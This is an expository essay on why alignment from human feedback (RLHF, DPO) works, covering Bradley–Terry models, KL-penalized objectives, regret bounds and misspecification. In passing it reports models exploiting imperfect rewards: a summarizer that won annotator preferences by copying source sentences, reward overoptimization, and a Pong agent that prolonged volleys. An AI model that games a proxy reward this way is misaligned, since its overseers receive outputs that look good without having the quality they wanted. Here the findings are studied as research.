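# Why alignment from human feedback works, and what its guarantees assume

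## How training on human comparisons works, and what a guarantee would say

Alignment from human feedback trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. Annotators read two or more responses to the same prompt and pick the best one. Training then uses their choices to change how likely the model is to produce different responses. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a scoring function to the choices and train the model to score well on it. Comparisons are useful because many goals are hard to write down as a formula and tedious to demonstrate, but most people can recognize a good answer when they see one.

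### From pretraining to policy optimization

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust a neural network until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3 was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The network can also write one token at a time, so it gives every possible response to a prompt some probability. The model is called the policy when it is treated as a rule that turns each prompt into a probability distribution over responses.

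The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which annotators write good responses to sample prompts and the model learns to imitate them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that ideal answers are expensive to write, and that for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer to imitate. The fine-tuned model usually serves as the reference policy, the fixed starting point that later training must stay close to.

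Annotators then compare responses. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several chatbots. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that positions change and the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, but the label doesn't show whether that was because of its accuracy, its length or its polite caveat.

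Developers use such labels to train a reward model, which gives them a score to optimize. They take a copy of the language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to give preferred responses higher numbers. In the last stage, policy optimization, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more likely.

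The amounts of data can be modest. To train InstructGPT, the model that made the method famous, OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for policy optimization (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Annotators ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

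### The results that called for an explanation

The method worked before anyone had much theory of why. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, without writing down a reward for backflips. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* and found that 5,000 comparisons were enough to change the style of GPT-2's prose. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters whose summaries annotators preferred to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

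The most striking case was InstructGPT, whose 1.3-billion-parameter version produced outputs that annotators preferred to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Policy optimization for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. InstructGPT also followed some instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although its training data was more than 96% English and contained little code. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant that Anthropic built the same year by similar means and retrained roughly every week on fresh comparisons.

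A small amount of data changed much of the model's behavior, including behavior that annotators had hardly looked at. That is more encouraging if there is a reason for it than if it was luck.

### From choices to a reward

The standard link between choices and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has the same form as the Elo ratings of chess players. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The model is then

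P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Annotators split 50–50 between two responses with equal rewards, prefer the better response 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and prefer it 88% of the time when they differ by 2. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that an annotator perceives each response's reward plus independent random noise and picks the response with the higher total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, this gives exactly the logistic formula.

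Fitting a reward model then means choosing r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the other, each comparison contributes the loss

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ).

The loss on a comparison is 0.31 if the reward model scores the winner higher by 1, and 1.31 if it scores the winner lower by 1. Minimizing this loss is ordinary logistic regression when the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, as Liu and colleagues note.

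The formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt therefore does not change any predicted choice, and the amount added can differ for each prompt. This means that scores of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another do not show that the model served the first user better.

### The penalized objective and its exact solution

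A policy that maximized the learned reward and nothing else would drift toward whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge a price for leaving the reference policy. With π for the policy in training and π₀ for the reference policy, the objective is to maximize

expected reward − β × KL(π, π₀).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves probability onto responses that π₀ rarely gives. The weight β sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence, so a small β means strong optimization. (*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) uses β for the inverse of this weight.) *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from August 2026, still presents this objective as the typical one.

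Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, annotators judged only how cheerful or vivid a passage was, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The best policy under this objective has an exact formula, and the derivation is short. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, go through it in these steps. Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. Maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the average, over responses drawn from π, of

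log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) − r(y)/β.

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the two terms combine into the logarithm of π(y) divided by π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β). That divisor is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z and define

q(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z.

The quantity to minimize is now KL(π, q) − log Z. Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are identical, so the best policy is q. This policy is the exponential tilt of the reference policy, obtained by multiplying each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescaling.

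Suppose a prompt has just three possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

At β = 1 the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The most likely response is B, even though C has the highest reward, because C's probability under the reference policy was too low. Halving β squares the multipliers and makes C the most likely response by a wide margin. Average reward rises from 0.50 under the reference policy to 1.06 at β = 1 and 1.59 at β = 0.5, while the divergence rises from zero to 0.30 and then 1.06.

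Always answering with C would earn a reward of 2, but its divergence is log 10, about 2.30. At β = 1, that leaves a net value of −0.30, which is worse than not training. A response with reference probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward, because zero times anything is zero.

### Running the formula backwards

The tilt turns a reward into a policy. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can also solve it for the reward:

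r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

The term with Z is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only differences between rewards. In the example at β = 1, B's probability went from 0.3 to 0.38 and A's from 0.6 to 0.28. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are about 0.23 for B and −0.77 for A, and their difference is the original reward gap of 1.

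Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry loss gives a loss with no reward model in it:

−log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] ).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It scores each response by how much the model's log-probability for that response has changed from the start of training. Each update makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other, and gives the most weight to pairs that the current scores rank wrongly. With an unrestricted policy and unlimited comparisons of every pair, DPO reaches the same policy as the two-stage method, which fits a reward model and then optimizes against it, often with PPO. In practice the results can differ. Basic DPO trains offline on a fixed set of comparisons, whereas PPO trains online on samples from the current policy.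 On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, Rafailov and colleagues measured a win rate against human-written summaries of about 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO.

### The form of a guarantee

Any guarantee for this kind of training is conditional. Christiano and colleagues already put it that way in 2017: if a reward function generates the human's preferences, then the trained agent ought to earn a high total reward according to that function. For tasks without such a function they had no number to report, and asked a person to judge the behavior instead. Later theorems spell out more conditions, and a typical one runs like this:

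> Suppose annotators choose by the Bradley–Terry model with some true reward, the reward model can represent that reward, the comparisons cover the responses a good policy would give, and the optimizer gets close to the best policy for the fitted reward. Then, with high probability, the trained policy's average regret over prompts from a given distribution is at most ε.

Regret is how much less value the policy achieves than the best policy under the stated objective. Theorems differ in how quickly ε shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The conditions concern the annotators, the function class, the data and the optimizer, and any of these conditions can fail.

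Under Bradley–Terry, annotators make fewer mistakes as the reward gap between two responses grows. At a gap of 5, they pick the worse response less than 1% of the time. Christiano and colleagues did not believe real people were this reliable, so they assumed that 10% of answers are random, which keeps the error rate above 5% however obvious the choice. Disagreement between annotators is harder to correct for. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time, which is what we would see if everyone picked the same response with probability 0.84, or if 84% of people always picked it and 16% never did. The dissenting votes are noise only in the first case.

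The condition on the function class, called realizability, is that the true reward is among the functions the learner can represent. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the reward can be written as a log-ratio of policies without loss of generality, provided the reference policy gives every response some probability. But the proof allows any policy, and a network of fixed size can only approximate most policies.

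Coverage, the condition on the data, matters because training moves the policy toward responses that may have been rare when annotators made their comparisons. In the example above, C makes up a tenth of the reference policy's responses. Suppose its score of 2 is an error and its true reward is −1. The average true reward then falls from 0.20 under the reference policy to 0.04 at β = 1 and −0.39 at β = 0.5. Christiano and colleagues saw a similar problem in the game Pong when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless volleys. For language models, Halpern and colleagues list three ways the fit must generalize: from the responses annotators compared to new ones, from the prompts in the dataset to new prompts, and from the annotators to the wider population of users.

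The tilt is the optimizer's target, and training may stop short of it. Ziegler and colleagues checked this with a small model and a known reward, for which they could estimate the best achievable result. After the usual amount of PPO training a significant gap remained, and much longer training closed most of it. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO reached higher reward than PPO at the same divergence on a similar task, even when PPO had access to the true reward. PPO's shortfall in that case must come from the optimization, since the reward it trained on was correct.

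Even when every condition holds, the theorem's conclusion is also limited because it is about an average. A regret of 0.01 could mean a negligible loss on every prompt, or no loss on 99% of prompts and a loss of 1 on the rest. The average is also taken over a particular distribution of prompts, which for InstructGPT came mostly from customers trying out OpenAI's models on its website.

### A good fit, a good policy and an aligned model

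Three claims are easy to confuse. The first is that the fit converges, meaning that the reward model's predictions approach the annotators' actual choice frequencies as the number of comparisons grows. The second is that the policy is near-optimal, meaning that its regret under the true reward is small. The third is that the model is aligned, in the sense that it does what people would want from it on reflection.

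Fitting a reward model well to human comparisons does not guarantee that a policy optimized against it will be good. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one model while scoring it with the other. The two scores rose together for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for optimization scored the policy higher than the other model did, an early sign of what researchers now call overoptimization. Both models had been trained on the same kind of data, but they disagreed about the responses that optimization favored.

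A policy can please annotators without being aligned, and the summaries in Ziegler and colleagues are still the clearest example. After training on 60,000 comparisons, annotators preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles, but the model was mostly copying whole sentences from the source. The researchers had told annotators to penalize inaccuracy and had not mentioned copying. They suspected that some annotators checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. The model succeeded by the annotators' choices, but the researchers called the result a mismatch with the quality they had wanted.

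Ouyang and colleagues said that InstructGPT reflects the judgment of about 40 contractors, the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and the customers who supplied the prompts. They did not claim that these were the right people to ask. A theorem about regret can't settle whose judgment should count, because it takes the true reward as given.

### Five accounts

Theorists have offered five main explanations of why the training works, and they disagree first of all about what a comparison is.

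- On the measurement account, each comparison is a noisy reading of one hidden reward, and enough readings pin it down.
- The reweighting account starts from the tilt: training shifts probability among responses the pretrained model could already give. The thesis by Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, draws on a 2022 paper arguing that RL with a KL penalty is better viewed as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy in the role of the prior.
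- The verifier account rests on judging being simpler than writing, so that a learner can find a good judge from limited data and use it to narrow the search for a good writer.
- On the voting account, annotators really do want different things, and fitting one reward to all of them amounts to a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues show that in an idealized setting the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses exactly as the Borda count does, a rule from eighteenth-century France.
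- The game account drops the reward altogether. It works with a general preference model, which gives a preference probability for every pair of responses, and looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

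## Feedback as noisy measurement of a hidden reward

On the measurement account, all annotators share one true reward, and each choice between two responses is a noisy measurement of their difference in reward. A single choice indicates only which response has the higher reward, and is sometimes wrong, but the frequency of errors over many choices gives information about the size of that difference.

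Suppose annotators compare the same two responses 100 times and the first wins 73 times. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best estimate of the reward gap is log(73/27), or about 1, with a standard error of about 0.23. After 10,000 comparisons with the same split, the standard error is 0.023. Annotators who never made mistakes would be less useful, because the first response would win every time. That would show which response has the higher reward but not the size of the gap, which the exponential tilt depends on.

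Nobody can collect comparisons for every pair of responses, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 responses of 100 tokens. The account therefore needs some structure that lets us estimate the rewards of all the other responses from comparisons of a few.

### How fast the fit converges

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, get that structure from a linear reward, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). Here φ(x, y) is a list of d known features of the prompt and response, which for a language model would be the activations just below its final layer. Only the d weights in θ are unknown, and the usual fit to the n recorded choices, known as maximum likelihood, estimates them. Leaving out a small correction term, the theorem is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

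√( average of (estimated gap − true gap)² ) ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) ),

where the average runs over the pairs that annotators compared and C is a constant.

The proof has two steps. First, the slope of the loss at the true weights is noise, an average of n independent terms with mean zero, and its size is about √(d/n). Second, the loss curves upward around the true weights at a rate of at least γ, so its minimum must be close to them. The rate γ shrinks exponentially as the range of possible rewards grows, because a comparison with a near-certain winner adds little information. At a reward gap of 5, one comparison carries about 1/38 as much information about the gap as it does when the rewards are equal.

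With 4,000 features and 100,000 comparisons, √(d/n) is 0.2 before constants, and halving it takes four times as many comparisons. The account is strongest here, because the bound doesn't depend on the number of possible responses and the error goes to zero as comparisons accumulate. Zhu and colleagues prove the same for rankings of several responses. Splitting each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, still recovers the reward, but fitting the whole ranking at once gives a less variable estimate when there is a lot of data.

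The weak point is the average on the left-hand side. It weights each pair of responses by how often annotators compared it, but a policy that optimizes the fitted reward may choose responses they rarely or never compared.

### A response that annotators rarely compare

Zhu and colleagues construct an example in which the fit converges but the policy is still bad. It has one prompt, four possible responses and effectively two features. The true weights are −1 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second.

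| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward after one unlucky choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Annotators compare responses 1 and 2 in all but one of the n comparisons, and they compare 2 and 3 once. Responses 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so the n − 1 comparisons between them measure that feature's weight very precisely. Only the comparison of 2 with 3 provides evidence about the first feature's weight. Response 3's reward is one point higher than response 2's, but under Bradley–Terry the annotator still picks response 2 with probability 0.27.

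When that happens, maximum likelihood raises the first weight as far as the preset limit on the weights allows, which gives the last column. A greedy policy, which always gives the response with the highest fitted reward, then gives response 1 and loses one point against response 4. The expected regret is therefore about 0.27 for large n. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, although one step of their printed proof requires n above 500.

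More data does not help, because all the new comparisons are of the pair that annotators have already compared many times. The convergence theorem still holds. The estimated gap between responses 2 and 3 is off by 2.36, but that pair has weight 1/n in the average, so the average error still goes to zero.

A pessimistic estimate avoids this problem. It keeps every set of weights that is consistent with the data up to the error bound, rather than just one. It scores each policy by the lowest reward the policy could have under any of these sets, and picks the policy with the highest score. Response 1 scores badly because its first feature might be very bad. Response 4 scores well even though no annotator has seen it, because its advantage over response 3 is exactly the second weight, which n − 1 comparisons have measured.

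With pessimism, the regret in this example shrinks at the rate 1/√n. In general, the regret of the pessimistic policy is at most the error bound above times a coverage coefficient, which measures how well the compared pairs cover the features of the best policy's responses. The comparisons need to cover only those features. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can beat the √(d/n) rate, up to constants, on every problem with a given level of coverage.

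Finding the lowest plausible reward is practical for linear rewards but not for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues suggest the KL penalty as a substitute, since it keeps the policy close to responses for which there is data. But the penalty protects against a badly measured response only if the reference policy rarely gives that response. In the example, with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives each of the four responses a quarter of the time, the exponential tilt still puts 80% of its probability on responses 1 and 2 after the unlucky choice. Its regret under the penalized objective is 0.60, however many comparisons there are.

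### Why the KL penalty speeds up learning

The penalty changes how errors in the reward affect regret. The derivation of the exponential tilt shows that the regret of any policy π under the penalized objective is exactly β KL(π, π*), where π* is the tilt of the true reward. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) states this identity for the policy that tilts toward a fitted reward.

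For small differences between two policies, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference. Suppose two responses have equal true rewards and equal reference probabilities, but the fitted reward scores them 0.2 apart. At β = 1, the tilted policy gives the higher-scored response 55% of the time, and its regret is 0.005. Halving the error to 0.1 cuts the regret to a quarter.

Without the penalty, the policy always gives the response with the higher fitted reward, so a small error can switch it entirely to the worse response. If the true gap is 0.1 and the fitted gap is off by 0.2 in the wrong direction, the policy loses the full 0.1. In the worst case, regret is therefore proportional to the error without the penalty, and to the squared error divided by β with it.

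After n comparisons the error in the reward is about 1/√n, so the worst-case regret is about 1/√n without the penalty and 1/n with it. Reaching regret ε offline therefore takes about 1/ε² comparisons without the penalty and 1/ε with it. In online training the regret adds up over rounds, and the total after T rounds grows like √T without the penalty (the sum of 1/√t) and like log T with it (the sum of 1/t). At T = 10,000, √T is 100 and log T is about 9.

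Part of the gain comes from an easier target. The penalized benchmark is a tilted policy that sometimes gives worse responses, so a policy can have low regret against it without always giving the best response. The error is also divided by β, so the advantage shrinks as optimization gets stronger.

### Greedy sampling

Until recently, the algorithms with such guarantees all needed confidence bounds. Online methods used them optimistically, favoring responses that might turn out to be good, while offline methods used them pessimistically. Practitioners mostly fit a reward and optimize against it without either adjustment. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, this is enough to get these guarantees. "Greedy" here means using the fitted reward without a confidence bound, and the policy is still the randomized tilt.

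In each round of their online procedure:

1. The learner draws a prompt, one response from the current policy, and one from the reference policy.
2. An annotator picks one of the two.
3. The learner refits the reward to all the comparisons so far by maximum likelihood.
4. The new policy is the exponential tilt of the reference policy by the fitted reward.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the total regret of the current policies over T rounds is at most a constant times

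e^(1/β) · D · log(N T / δ).

N is the number of reward functions the learner can choose from. D is the eluder dimension, which measures how long a sequence of new comparisons can keep exposing disagreements between reward functions that agreed on the earlier ones. For offline training, the tilted policy has regret at most ε once the number of comparisons reaches

(6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · K · log(N/δ) / ε.

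K, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio of how often the reference policy would produce a pair of responses to how often that pair appears in the dataset. It is about 1 when the dataset's responses come from the reference policy.

The theorems assume Bradley–Terry choices, a finite class of reward functions that contains the true one, an exact maximum-likelihood fit and an exact tilt. Standard arguments extend the result to infinite classes. Rewards must also lie between 0 and 1, which is restrictive because it means annotators prefer the best possible response to the worst at most 73% of the time. If rewards spanned a range R instead, the tilt could change probabilities by a factor of up to e^(R/β), which is already about 22,000 when R = 1 and β = 0.1.

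The exponential factor comes from the central step of the proof. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, tilting changes a response's reference probability by at most a factor of e^(1/β). Wu and colleagues first bound the regret in each round by the average squared error of the fitted reward, divided by β, which is the quadratic effect described above. That average is over the responses of a tilted policy, which might favor responses with little data. But because tilting changes probabilities by a bounded factor, the average is at most e^(1/β) times the average over responses from the reference policy. The data always includes responses from the reference policy, so the algorithm needs no separate exploration, but the regret bound includes a factor that is exponential in 1/β.

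This does not contradict the failure in the four-response example. That dataset compared responses 2 and 3 only once, no matter how large it grew, and never included response 4. K is therefore infinite for a reference policy that gives all four responses, and the offline theorem provides no guarantee. If annotators had compared pairs drawn from that reference policy, a fixed share of the comparisons would have been between responses 2 and 3, and with enough data they would have outweighed the unlucky choice. Greedy fitting therefore depends more on drawing data from the right source than on pessimism.

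Wu and colleagues also ran simulations with six responses, linear rewards and β = 1. Greedy sampling converged at nearly the same rate as optimistic methods and accumulated slightly more regret, in line with its worse constants.

### When only the best response matters

Log T regret may still understate how fast the reward model learns enough for some uses. Penalized regret falls to zero only when every probability in the policy is right. But generating several responses and showing the user the one with the highest reward, for example, only requires the reward model to rank the best response first. Kang measures the reward lost by always taking the top-ranked response, and calls it temperature-zero regret. Zhu and colleagues bound the same quantity for greedy policies.

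Kang proves that, under an extra condition on the rewards, expected temperature-zero regret falls exponentially with the number of offline comparisons drawn from the reference policy. In the online setting, the total regret stays below a fixed constant no matter how many rounds are run. The table gives the three sets of rates without their constants.

| What regret measures | Offline comparisons for regret ε | Online regret over T rounds | What the rate depends on |
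| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward of the top-ranked response | 1/ε² | √T | Pessimism offline, optimism online |
| Penalized objective | 1/ε | log T | A KL penalty, with constants exponential in 1/β |
| Reward of the top-ranked response | log(1/ε) | Bounded | A uniform gap between best and second best |

At ε = 0.01 the offline entries are 10,000, 100 and about 5.

The extra condition is that for every prompt, the best response beats the second best by at least a fixed amount Δ. This is why the last row doesn't contradict the √(d/n) lower bound of Zhu and colleagues. In the problems used to prove that bound, the gap between the two best responses shrinks as n grows, so it always stays just too small to detect. With a fixed gap, the fitted reward eventually becomes accurate enough to rank the best response first, and its remaining errors no longer affect which response is chosen.

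The gap must hold for every reward function the learner might fit, not just the true one, which is a severe restriction. Under this condition, two reward functions that differ by less than Δ/2 everywhere must agree on the best response to every prompt. In a linear model or a neural network, a series of small changes to the weights can usually turn any reward function into any other. If every function along the way has the gap, they all agree on the best responses, and there is nothing to learn. So the theorem is nontrivial only for classes that fall into separate clusters with no path between them. Learning then means picking the right cluster from a finite list, and errors in such problems do fall exponentially. The linear class in Kang's own simulation fails the condition, as the paper acknowledges, because it includes the reward that is zero everywhere.

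For open-ended text, the gap is hard to believe even for the true reward alone. Replacing "however" with "but" in the best answer to a question produces a different response with almost the same reward. Kang replies that the condition is meant for cases where the best response is better by an amount people would notice, and cites research showing that people are indifferent between very similar options. But if people are indifferent between two responses, those responses have tied rewards, and the condition requires a unique best response. Treating paraphrases as a single response doesn't solve the problem. A chain of tiny edits can lead from an excellent answer to a poor one, and any way of dividing the chain into groups puts two nearly identical responses in different groups.

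A gap is more plausible when there are only a few distinct candidates, such as the options in a multiple-choice question, but even then it rarely holds for every prompt. Kang's simulation had only six responses, and the code had to draw 47 random problems to find one with a gap of at least 0.2 on all 20,000 prompts. In that problem the smallest gap was 0.27 and the average was 1.90, so most prompts had a clear best response, and whether the condition held depended on the few that were close. Given the gap, the results matched the theory's predictions well. Online regret per round was close to zero well before round 100, and an exponential curve fitted the offline results better than a 1/n curve (R² of 0.88 against 0.66).

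A more realistic assumption is that close calls are rare. Suppose the share of prompts with a gap below t is proportional to t. A reward error of size e then changes the top response on a share of prompts proportional to e, and each mistake loses at most about e in reward. On this rough calculation, regret is proportional to e², or 1/n. It shrinks faster than the worst-case rate of 1/√n, but much more slowly than exponentially.

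### How much of Bradley–Terry the account needs

All these results assume that annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and that the learner can represent the true reward. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, distinguish two ways these assumptions can fail. First, the preference model can be wrong, either because the link function, which turns reward gaps into choice probabilities, is not logistic or because choices don't depend on a reward gap at all. Second, the true reward can lie outside the class of functions the learner can fit, even if the preference model is right.

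If the link function is wrong, the choice of which pairs to compare can change the fitted rewards even with unlimited data, whereas under a correct model it affects only the precision of the estimate. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, tests links that average two shifted logistic curves, such as ½σ(4(t − 1.5)) + ½σ(4(t + 1.5)) for a reward gap t. Under this link, annotators prefer the better response 56% of the time at a gap of 1 and 94% at a gap of 2. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, and a developer fits Bradley–Terry to the choices. The fitted gap between A and C is 0.48 if annotators compare only A with B and B with C, but 2.76 if they compare A with C directly. At β = 1, the tilt would multiply the odds of C against A by 1.6 in the first case and by 16 in the second.

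Kallus shows that we don't need to know the link. We can assume only that it is some increasing function from the reward gap to the probability of a choice, and that it is the same for every comparison. The gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If we stretched the gaps by another increasing function m, they would still have to add up this way, so m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v). The only increasing functions with this property multiply by a constant. Choices therefore determine the reward up to its scale, provided each prompt has at least three responses and the set of comparisons is rich enough.

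Losing the scale matters for the tilt because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Kallus avoids this problem by limiting how far the policy may diverge from the reference policy, instead of fixing the penalty β for diverging. The best policy within that limit is the same whatever the scale. For simple policy classes that contain this best policy, the error of one of the proposed methods shrinks at a rate of about √(log n / n), close to the usual rate when the link is known. This method estimates the link by regressing choices on the reward gaps that the current policy implies, and it is designed so that small errors in the estimated link have little effect.

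In a simulation with ten responses and 1,000 comparisons, this method and DPO performed similarly when the link was logistic. DPO got steadily worse as the link moved away from logistic, and the new method was the best throughout. Kallus found a similar decline for DPO with a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 5,000 prompts, although the new method was noisier there. That experiment had only four runs, and its labels came from a reward model and an artificial link. It shows that DPO is sensitive to the link, but it doesn't show that real annotators depart from the logistic link enough to matter.

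The requirement that every comparison share the same link is harder to drop. If some pairs are harder to judge than others, and we assume only that the better response wins more than half the time, choices show which response in each pair is better but not by how much. Kallus notes that this is generally too little to recover anything much more complex than a linear reward, even up to scale. So the measurement account doesn't require the logistic curve, but it does require annotators' error rates to depend on the reward gap in the same way for every pair.

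### When the true reward is outside the class

Error guarantees are weaker for neural reward models, even when the models can represent the true reward. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound has a term that depends on how strongly the reward curves as its parameters change, and this term does not vanish as n grows. They leave open whether a better analysis could remove it. They do show that the true parameters minimize the loss given infinite data, but they don't guarantee a rate at which the estimate approaches those parameters.

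If no function in the class matches the true reward, more data cannot close the gap. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, bound the damage. They assume that some function in the class is within ζ of the true reward for every prompt and response. Their bound on penalized regret over T rounds is a constant times

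(1/β) · ( D · log(N T / δ) + T ζ² ).

The first part is the familiar logarithmic regret. The second grows in proportion to T, so the upper bound on regret per round never falls below a constant times ζ²/β. We would expect this from a permanent reward error of size ζ, because the KL penalty makes regret quadratic in the error. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ζ = 0.1, ζ²/β is 0.01 at β = 1 and 0.1 at β = 0.1.

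This result does not cover training on human comparisons, which Hong and colleagues leave for future work. The learner observes noisy numerical rewards and uses an optimistic algorithm that needs to know ζ in advance, although they describe a standard way to search over possible values. The condition on ζ is also strict, because a single response whose reward the class badly overestimates makes ζ large.

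Ye and colleagues try to learn better policies when the reward model is misspecified. They train a second, more flexible preference model on the same comparisons. Developers usually know the reference policy, so they can generate any number of extra response pairs, and the flexible model predicts how annotators would judge them. The method adds the average loss on these predicted choices to the usual loss and subtracts the loss on the flexible model's predictions for the original pairs. These two terms cancel on average but reduce the noise in the estimate. Ye and colleagues prove that this lowers the variance of the fitted parameters and the regret of the resulting policy when the reward model is misspecified. When the reward model is correct, the method makes no difference in large samples. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, the method's responses won between 53% and 98%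 of comparisons against nine other methods.

However, because the additions cancel on average, the method converges to the same reward function as ordinary fitting, and it needs fewer comparisons to do so. If the class does not contain the true reward, both methods have the same remaining error even with unlimited data.

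## Feedback as reweighting of what the pretrained model can already do

The measurement account explains how comparisons can determine a reward, but not why OpenAI needed only tens of thousands of prompts to turn a text predictor into InstructGPT, or why the change carried over to languages that made up little of the training data. On the reweighting account, the pretrained model could already write good responses but did not write them often. Comparisons only have to show which existing behaviors people like, and that takes much less information than teaching a model to write.

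### The tilt as Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by a likelihood (the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true) and rescales the results to sum to one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the exponential tilt has the same form. The reference policy is the prior over responses, exp(reward/β) is the likelihood, and the trained policy is the posterior.

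Rejection sampling can produce the tilted distribution. We draw a response from the reference policy and keep it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. Otherwise we discard it and draw again. The kept responses follow the tilted distribution exactly. In the earlier example, A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, so with β = 1 we keep every C, 37% of the Bs and 14% of the As. About 29% of all draws pass, and 34% of those are C, which is the probability the tilt gives it. The "evidence" is that the response passed this test, and a larger β makes the test less strict. In the terms of *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty therefore produces a modest update.

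This reading explains why the objective needs a penalty even when the reward is perfect. Without one, the best policy gives the single highest-reward response every time, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. With the penalty, the best policy is a posterior, which keeps much of the variety of its prior. They also distinguish failures where developers define the wrong posterior from failures where the optimizer misses the right one. They argue that reinforcement learning is not essential, because other methods that minimize divergence from a target distribution do about as well, while reinforcement learning without the penalty degenerates.

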